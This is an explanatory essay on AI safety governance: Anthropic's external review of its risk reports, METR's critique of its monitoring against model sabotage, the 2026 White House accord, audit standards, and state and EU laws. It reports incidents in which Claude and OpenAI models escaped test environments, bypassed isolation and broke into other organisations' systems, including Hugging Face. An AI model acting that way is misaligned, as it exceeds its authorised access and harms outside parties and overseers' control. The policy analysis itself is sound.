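The reviewers get the report with only the redactions that Anthropic considers legally necessary, and the company expects to spend some time answering their questions. It may divide the report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them reads each part. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish a written assessment of eight matters within 30 days of receiving the report. Four concern the substance: whether the report contains enough information, how sound the reasoning is, where the reviewers disagree, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. The other four concern the redactions, including whether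 any of them is material to a disagreement. The reviewers may not reveal confidential information, such as a model's size, cost or design, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

Outside review mostly happens after the executives have decided to go ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then send it to the board and the trust, and the reviewers receive it within a week of that. Their comments could therefore appear five weeks after the executives' decision, when some of the models may have been on sale for months. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require this later.

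The policy requires a review only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated research, and if the redactions are so extensive that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The second condition is sensible, because any competent researcher can review a lightly redacted report. The first is a problem, because Anthropic can avoid a compulsory review by concluding that its models have not crossed the threshold, and that conclusion may be the one that most needs checking. The trust can request a review at any time, which partly makes up for this, although that review may be private.

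### METR's review of October 2026

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed the threshold, so the first condition for a compulsory review was not met. METR nevertheless assessed the section on automated research and, on 20 October, published a review of the section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. That section concerns the risk that a model working inside Anthropic might sabotage the company's research or safety tests.

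Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its July models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of the company's safeguards or the way it had trained them to behave.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. The two organisations agreed on the level of risk but disagreed about how much Anthropic had done to establish it. That disagreement becomes more important as models improve, because their limited abilities will no longer be a reason to think the risk is low. Safety would then depend on Anthropic's safeguards, which METR doubted would be sufficient.

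Examples that Anthropic had redacted also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public could not have worked this out, and METR was able to report it without publishing any of the redacted material. I think this is the best argument for outside review and also a reason not to take a redacted report at face value, even when the company lists every redaction and gives a respectable reason for each.

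METR is not fully independent. It helped develop this kind of safety policy, and it depends on AI companies for access to their models. A company could stop inviting a reviewer that embarrassed it, though the severity of the October review suggests that this has not made METR timid.

The bigger weaknesses of outside reviews are that they are slow and not binding. METR's review appeared more than three months after the date the report covered. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic published the system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The policy does not require the company to answer a critical review or act on it.

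### The four commitments of the September accord

Anthropic wrote those rules for itself and can change them. The accord that Trump announced on 29 September 2026 extends some of the same ideas to six companies. The published document is titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. Duball uses the accord's other name, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

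The text is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
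2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety.

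Large listed companies guard against false accounts in much the same way, with financial controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of independent directors. This arrangement is meant to let an employee who notices a problem reach the directors without going through the executive who caused it.

The phrase about hacking refers to real events. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. In the best-known case, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the model had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

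Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before that breach. Executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. The second and fourth commitments seem designed for cases like this, where someone inside the company knows about a weakness but its leaders are in a hurry.

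The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had signed the White House's 2023 commitments. Microsoft still supports outside audits, and its proposals go well beyond what the accord asks for. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for internal evaluation, assessment by qualified third parties, and compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

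The accord contains no penalties. Duball reports that nobody announced any way to enforce it, and Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that it names no auditors. Deutscher adds that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. For a company that already has a safety team and controls, the outside auditor is probably the main change.

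### What the companies promised to do by January

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines, which the White House published that evening. Political Wire quotes Semafor's description of "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord". That description may be accurate, since a government can announce a deadline without attaching a penalty. The White House's statement is more informative because its verbs vary. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* carries a Reuters report that quotes the statement at some length, and Stan lists the dates.

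| Deadline | What each company is to do | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim" |

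The quoted wording gives no one a right to act if a company misses a date. The commitment to a board meeting is even weaker, because a company that tried to arrange one and failed would have kept its promise.

Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. This may be practical, since an auditor could help make the standards testable, but a firm that helps write a standard should not be the only one to judge whether its client meets it. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, but as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline. At their first meeting, the directors may have little to read except the company's own account.

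Outsiders will be able to check some of this in January. A company can easily announce that it has a team, a roadmap and an auditor, but its promise to hire an auditor does not oblige it to publish the firm's name, the contract or the questions the auditor will ask.

The task force could press for those details, but it is not a neutral judge. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic in March. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with Trump. These facts don't show that the task force will treat a company unfairly, but they make a company's standing with the administration weak evidence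 of how well it has kept the accord.

### What a financial audit has

The accord provides less than the word "auditor" suggests, because audits of a frontier model's safety controls are not defined in the way financial audits are. Regulators and professional bodies have spent decades defining financial audits, so when an accounting firm signs a listed company's accounts, investors know roughly what the firm did.

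| | Financial audit of a listed US company | The accord | Anthropic's external review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Published accounting and auditing rules | None yet | Eight matters to assess, but no pass mark |
| Who may do it | A registered firm of licensed accountants, which an oversight board inspects | Undefined | People experienced in testing for dangerous abilities, with the trust's approval |
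| Independence | The company pays, but its independent directors hire the firm, which may not audit its own consulting work | Required but undefined | No financial interest or close personal ties, though payment is possible |
| Result | A formal opinion in the annual report | A report to the board committee | A public written review |

Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that these gaps would let two developers meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. An evaluator could agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a verdict on the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosed conflicts of interest, published methods and an independent check on the quality of each assessment. Schellman, the firm she runs, sells accredited assessments of AI systems and would gain from such rules, but her point about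 scope is correct.

A standard has to contain numbers. Suppose a company uses software to detect models that try to enter other organisations' systems, and an auditor tests it by planting 60 fake attempts in the logs. The software catches all 60, but software that missed 1 attempt in 20 would still do so about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). To be equally confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, the auditor would have to plant about 3,000. Until someone decides which miss rate is acceptable, two honest auditors can run the same test and reach opposite opinions. The planted attempts also have to resemble what a capable model would really do, which is much harder to establish than how many are needed.

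Qualified people are also hard to find. Desai points out that the specialists who understand how models behave and how attackers use them usually don't know how to assess a company's controls and the evidence for them. METR's staff mostly have the first kind of expertise, and the large accounting firms mostly have the second. A good audit would probably need both, and 28 days is a short time to assemble such a team.

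Even financial auditors depend on their clients for their fees. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. Andersen approved the accounts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress responded by restricting the consulting work that auditors may do for their clients and by giving independent directors control over hiring auditors. AI developers could go further at little cost. They could pay into a common fund and have somebody else choose the auditors and pay them from it, or they could fix the fee and the length of the contract in advance so that an auditor would not lose its next payment over an unfavorable report.

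The most important difference may be that a financial auditor's opinion is public. Investors can read it in the annual report, and a refusal to approve the accounts is news. Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, the auditor reports to a committee of the board, and none of the four commitments includes publishing the findings. If an auditor concluded that a company's controls did not work, the committee could accept a plan to repair them and the company could truthfully say it had complied with the accord, without the public learning of the problem.

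Some of the missing pieces already exist in other markets. Deutscher mentions AIUC-1, a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 after consulting AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms. Desai describes a joint offering by AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used examination of a company's controls over data and security, and repeats the technical tests every quarter. These audits help businesses decide whether to trust an AI agent with their customers' data. They would need a lot of new material to determine whether a developer's own models might sabotage its research, but the quarterly retesting is worth copying. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

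An AI audit could reasonably promise less than its name implies. An auditor can establish that a monitor was running, that staff read its alerts and that the company fixed the faults they found. Whether the models would cause a catastrophe if these safeguards failed is a judgment about the future, and METR's reviews show that two well-informed groups can disagree widely about the evidence. Anthropic's policy separates the two tasks. Besides the external reviews of its risk reports, the company commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether they produced good results. If the accord's auditors check only whether companies followed their procedures, they should say so on the first page.

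### How much the directors can do

Directors can demand documents that outsiders will not see, and they can dismiss the chief executive, but their power is limited when one shareholder can remove them. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so a board committee there could delay a model against his wishes only as long as he let its members stay. The accord calls for an independent committee but, in Mascellino's account, does not address companies that have a controlling owner.

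Since 2024, OpenAI's board has had a safety committee that can delay releases. This power did not prevent the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing, before release. A committee that meets a few times a year and reads reports prepared by staff is better placed to investigate problems after they happen than to notice them beforehand.

Internal channels therefore matter as much as the committee. At Anthropic, staff can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, whether or not the company found them justified, and must be told promptly of any justified report that involves a material safety risk. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, in which someone agrees not to criticise an employer, to stop people from raising safety concerns. None of the accord's four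 commitments mentions protection for staff who report problems, a strange omission given how many earlier incidents insiders knew about first.

### A start, or a substitute

The accord's defenders do not claim that it is complete. "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do", Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing, according to Duball. "It is that this is a start." In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered. Scribner and colleagues report that House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as "a statement of principles" that "sets forth expectations".

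Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center, an internet research centre at Harvard, told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies. In his view, a better audit clause would not help much, because the company would still decide what to do about the findings while its rivals kept moving. The public may tend to agree. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken less than two weeks before the signing, which The Straits Times cites, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

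Pascal is probably right that audits alone cannot change the incentives to hurry. But audits are useful with or without a law, since a regulator has to find out whether a company's controls are weak before punishing it for them. If the companies use the coming months to work out how to test a monitor or what an evaluator needs to see, a later law could use the results.

The commitments will be a first step only if further measures follow. The White House added dates within ten weeks, which modestly supports the defenders' case. But Trump opposes federal legislation, and his remarks suggest doubts about outside inspection. On the day he signed a document that calls for outside auditors, he told reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". He also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI, but he didn't name any potential members.

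The companies could repair the weakest part of the accord without a law or action by the president. Each could name its auditor, publish the scope of the work and let the auditor publish its opinion, with redactions where necessary. Anthropic has already let METR publish criticism of the company, so the other five would find it hard to argue that doing the same would be too damaging.

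## How voluntary promises gain legal force

The accord of September 2026 contains no penalties, but a company can still end up in court over a public promise. A regulator may argue that the promise deceived customers, and a party whose contract includes the promise may enforce it. Investors may sue over what the company told them. A legislature can also require companies to publish their safety policies and follow them.

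### Deception, contracts and investors

American federal and state laws forbid businesses to deceive consumers, including about safety. These laws can make a company's own policy binding. For example, after the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, the company accepted a legal order in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, partly under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and advertising that assured parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. According to PPC Land (2026), the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. A court may treat a phrase like "core to our mission" as ordinary sales talk because it is too vague to prove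 false. It would be much easier to sue a company that promised four weeks of outside testing but allowed only one week.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that endangers the community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them.

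OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the charge of deception, because a company can mislead people about a problem its rivals share.

Contracts can bind a company more precisely, but usually only the parties can enforce them. OpenAI needed approval from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to restructure in 2025, which gave him unusual bargaining power. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays a Politico report that he obtained a binding agreement with security commitments, including review of each model by an internal committee. Few regulators will get a similar opportunity, because most AI companies don't need a state's permission to reorganise.

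Under securities law, investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important to its value, though in a fraud case they generally have to show that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless. Anthropic's November declaration that it had met its automated-research threshold appeared in a securities filing, so the company had a legal reason to word it carefully. But investors sue over lost money, so they would have little to claim if a broken safety promise endangered the public without affecting the company's value.

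### What California requires companies to publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, so the state does not need to show that anyone relied on a promise. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, provides the full text as *California SB 53* (2025).

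A large developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Its framework must describe its approach to ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from models it uses internally. The developer must also supply other information:

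| What | When | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any material change to the framework, with a justification | Within 30 days | The public |
| A report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments | By the time of release | The public |
| A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses | The state's emergency office, in confidence |
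| A critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The emergency office, or a suitable authority in urgent cases |

A system card can serve as the report on a new model, so a large developer now risks a fine if it publishes the card weeks after release, as several did in 2025. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it lets a third party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could argue that this exception covers a public "experimental" release, such as Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that argument would be weak if millions of people were using the model for their work.

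The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It protects employees responsible for handling critical safety risks who report serious dangers or violations. Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is 0.005% of a year's sales.

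SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of its categories of critical incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. An analysis by the California Legislature lists an amendment that narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls the omission a mistake. The reported claims in Bonta's November suit rest on older, more general laws, which can apply to conduct that SB 53 does not describe.

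### What counts as breaking your own framework

A company breaks SB 53 if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what constitutes a violation "remains legally unclear". One difficulty is that many frameworks leave the important decisions to the company. If a framework lets the chief executive accept whatever risk remains, as OpenAI's does, a risky release may comply with it as long as the chief executive approved the release after the required meetings.

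The first public dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the company's framework required safeguards at that level against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

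OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". The company interpreted it as requiring these safeguards only if a model combined High cyber abilities with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had said so in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it believed lacked such autonomy. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

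A court would first have to decide who benefits from unclear wording. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project's reading. But they are also reluctant to impose penalties under a rule whose meaning was uncertain, which would favour OpenAI's reading.

The system card may not help OpenAI much either. If its explanation materially changed the framework, the company had to publish the new version and justify it, and if it only clarified the framework, the case still depends on the original words. OpenAI could defend its statements about compliance by showing that it made them reasonably and in good faith, but the text of SB 53 has no equivalent defence for a company that fails to follow its framework because it honestly misread it.

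The law also doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company leaves out a promised safeguard for 30 days, the state might count one violation or 30, so the maximum penalty would be $1 million or $30 million.

Bonta's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating the Midas Project's allegation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a court may never rule on the question unless he brings a case.

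### Whether the law encourages weaker promises

A law that punishes broken promises but sets no minimum for them gives companies a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". He said companies must be honest about the plan and follow it, but are free to change it. A company that promises tests "as appropriate" instead of every three months can almost never miss a deadline.

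Companies may also become less candid. If a large developer disclosed today that it had finished its evaluations three days late, as Anthropic did in 2024, it would be admitting to a possible violation. The fine for such a small slip would probably be low, but a company's lawyers may still prefer a policy without deadlines.

The evidence that this is happening is thin. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but Holden Karnofsky had begun pushing for that change in February 2025, seven months before the law passed, and gave reasons unrelated to fines. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, but they compared versions published before the law took effect. Companies were already loosening their frameworks, so it is hard to attribute later changes to SB 53.

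The law also somewhat discourages companies from weakening their frameworks, because they must publicly explain each material change. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework could provide better evidence. If the new version replaces the disputed clause with a clear test for autonomy, the threat of enforcement will have helped, or at least done no harm. If it says only that OpenAI will add safeguards where it considers them necessary, Johnston's worry will look justified.

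### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with California's 15 days. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Terms.Law (2026). It also takes effect at the start of 2027, and its annual independent audits begin in 2028. If the auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily.

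The European Union gives companies less discretion. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on everyone who supplies general-purpose models in the EU. Suppliers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must test them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes in detail how to comply. Signing the Code is optional, but a company that refuses has the same duties and must show that it meets them in some other way.

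OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Signing gives a company a clearer idea of what the regulator expects. Meta can choose its methods more freely but will have to explain them more fully.

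Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. SB 53, by contrast, lets a company choose how strict its framework is. A signatory that deleted its risk thresholds to avoid breaking them would not be following the Code, and the duties in the Act would still apply.

For the first year the Commission could not fine developers for neglecting these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes, restrict the model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's limit for one violation. The Commission can check a company's account of a model against the Commission's own tests. If the company has misunderstood the risk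 rather than hidden it, this power matters more than the size of the fine.

### Government access before release

In early June 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models before release. The order says it creates no mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have imposed licensing, because that would have required authority from an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

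On 12 June the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the Fable 5 measure as a ban on use by foreigners. A public service cannot easily verify every user's nationality, so such a ban can block all users. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

By then OpenAI had limited the release of its own new models. According to RANE (2026), the company confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default".

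In August, the leading companies agreed to the framework at the White House. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. The administration has not published the framework. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that reportedly determine which models the framework covers. Open-weight models appear to fall outside it. Even the developer's staff would reportedly have limited access to a model during its review, so the framework may restrain internal use more than most of the companies' own commitments do.

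Critics from different political camps regard this as licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the framework is voluntary "in name only". Even without a written duty to submit models, they argue, a company that has watched the government remove a rival's product will ask before releasing its own because it expects trouble if it doesn't.

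Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as a sign that the policy extended to the whole industry. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration might only be punishing Anthropic, with which it was already in dispute. OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration, which makes Lee's reading more convincing.

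A sudden withdrawal hurts customers who have built a model into their work more than a late launch does, and nobody could have known on 12 June that Anthropic's models would be off the market for only 19 days. Because that was shorter than the longest review under the framework, a company that counted only lost days might risk a withdrawal rather than go through review.

So in June the arrangement worked as licensing for at least two companies, but without the protections that a licensing law would normally provide, such as published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. Whether it still works as licensing depends on what happens to a developer that releases a covered model without offering it for review. The White House accord in September dealt with companies' internal controls and auditors, so it did not settle this.

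### Do promises prepare the ground for law or delay it?

The White House described the 2023 commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", and they were to last until regulations covered the same issues. The text leaves unclear whether a state law is enough to end them, and whether each promise ends separately. California's SB 53 now requires reports on new models and a policy on securing unreleased weights, but not watermarks or bug bounties. A company could argue that its promise to publish reports has expired while its promise on watermarks continues. That argument would gain it little in California, where the law now requires the reports.

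SB 53 is good evidence that promises can lead to law. In the bill's opening findings, California's legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. It concluded that some were not reporting consistently or fully enough, and made publication compulsory. The law came two years after Anthropic published its first framework. Because the practice already existed, lawmakers did not have to invent it, and the largest companies could hardly claim that complying was impossible.

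*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes how SB 53 can also help the state write better rules. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.) Regulating too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting too long leaves people exposed. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state can use that evidence when it writes rules. For this to work, companies have to disclose their failures as well as their methods, but the most revealing reports under SB 53 are confidential.

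The opposing view is that promises let companies prevent stronger laws. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the legislature weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. According to the California Legislature, the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. A year earlier, the governor had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047.

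Companies can lobby against a bill whether or not they have promised anything, so these events don't show that the promises caused the delay. Better evidence would be lawmakers who voted against a bill because they thought voluntary commitments were enough. The critics have a stronger point about what the laws contain. California required companies to publish their frameworks, which they had already agreed to do, and left them to decide how much risk to take. The promises probably led to a disclosure law sooner, and may have made it easier for legislators to require only disclosure.

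Incidents have since weakened the case for relying on promises alone. After the summer's breaches, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" and called for compulsory reporting with powers to investigate. OpenAI had written in June that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments". Barmann notes that OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive federal bill, but it has not passed.

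A law that a company supports can still delay regulation if it overrides existing laws before its own rules work. OpenAI's June proposal would turn the state laws into a federal one and then override the states. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would test models before release, but it could not block them, and a company could release its model if the tests ran late. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the methods for many of those tests do not exist yet. If Congress overrides the states first, SB 53 could stop applying years before its replacement works. Anthropic's rival proposal would let the government block a model that failed its tests, but that plan would also need workable tests. Congress could avoid the gap by leaving the state laws in force until the federal testers are ready.

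## Scoring whether companies keep their promises

Academics and nonprofits do most of the public checking of whether AI companies keep their promises, while governments decide what to require. They turn promises into questions, look for evidence and score the answers. Their scores measure three things: how much a promise commits a company to, what the company can show it has done, and how experts judge its conduct overall.

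A company that promises to pay outsiders who find flaws in its models could do well on one kind of assessment and badly on others. A researcher scoring the promise would look at its wording, such as whether the company "will" or only "may" offer rewards. A researcher scoring the evidence would look for a web page where people can report a flaw and claim the money. A panel judging conduct might weigh the scheme against the company's lawsuits, lobbying and treatment of critics.

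### Thirty questions about the White House promises

Wang and colleagues scored the public evidence that companies had kept the White House commitments of 2023. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each taken from a phrase in the text. They answered every question for each of the 16 signatories, making 480 judgements. A company got a point if it had published enough to show that it had done what the phrase describes. The researchers used only material that the companies themselves had released by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. For questions about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship, which for OpenAI was o1.

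The promise to protect model weights became three questions. This is how OpenAI did on them:

| Question | What OpenAI had published | Point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it store and use the weights in a suitably secure environment? | A description of its secure research environments | 1 |
| Does it have a programme to detect threats from insiders? | Nothing that the researchers found | 0 |
| Does it limit access to people whose jobs require it? | A description of AccessManager, its system for authorising access | 1 |

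Two points out of three gave OpenAI 67% for this commitment. Repeating the exercise for the other seven produces its total.

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Sharing information | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Protecting weights | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Rewarding people who report flaws | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Publishing reports on models | 5 of 7 | 71% |
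| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Helping with society's problems | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Total | 25 of 30 | 83% |

The total of 83% weights each question equally, so the commitment on reports counts three and a half times as much as the one on rewards. If each commitment is weighted equally instead, OpenAI's score is the average of the eight shares, or 85%. The same change reverses the order of Google and Microsoft. Google leads by 77% to 73% (23 points to 22) when questions are weighted equally, but Microsoft leads by 74% to 72% when commitments are, mainly because it earned both points for rewards and Google earned one. The White House text gives no weights, so neither total is more correct, and a gap of a few percentage points between two companies means very little.

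OpenAI scored highest, followed by Anthropic with 80%. The average was 53%, or 49% if each commitment counts equally. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, while the other companies had signed at least fifteen months before. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership itself explains a little of this gap, since it could earn a company two of the points for sharing information.

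All 16 companies had reported what their models can do, which also promotes their products, but none got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

Companies did worst on protecting weights, with an average of 17%. That excludes three points that the researchers gave Palantir by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. Including those points raises the average to 23%. Palantir also got four default points for marking content, since its main products do not generate sound or images, so half of its 14 points were for promises that did not apply to it. Without those questions, Palantir would have scored 7 points out of 23, or 30%, rather than 47%.

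### Why a zero can mean silence

A zero in this study means the researchers found no published document that was good enough. It does not show that the company broke its promise, because seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything about how they kept them. Google got zeros for securing its model weights and for detecting insider threats because it had published nothing clear about either for Gemini, but it would be surprising if a company of its size and experience did neither.

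Some companies got zeros because they had published too little detail. Adobe said it had red-teamed its image generator, Firefly, but did not say which risks it tested for. Salesforce counted its bug bounty towards its commitments but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had all published safety tests, but the researchers gave them no point for safety evaluations because none of the tests covered severe risks such as biological weapons. That reading is reasonable, since the White House text mentions dangerous capabilities, but a more lenient scorer could have accepted the tests.

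Companies could also earn a point with little effort. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned one for outside red-teaming by taking part in a single public event in 2023. Meta earned one for protecting children through its partnership with Thorn and the US clearing house for child exploitation, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of that exploitation. The researchers chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other actions undermined them.

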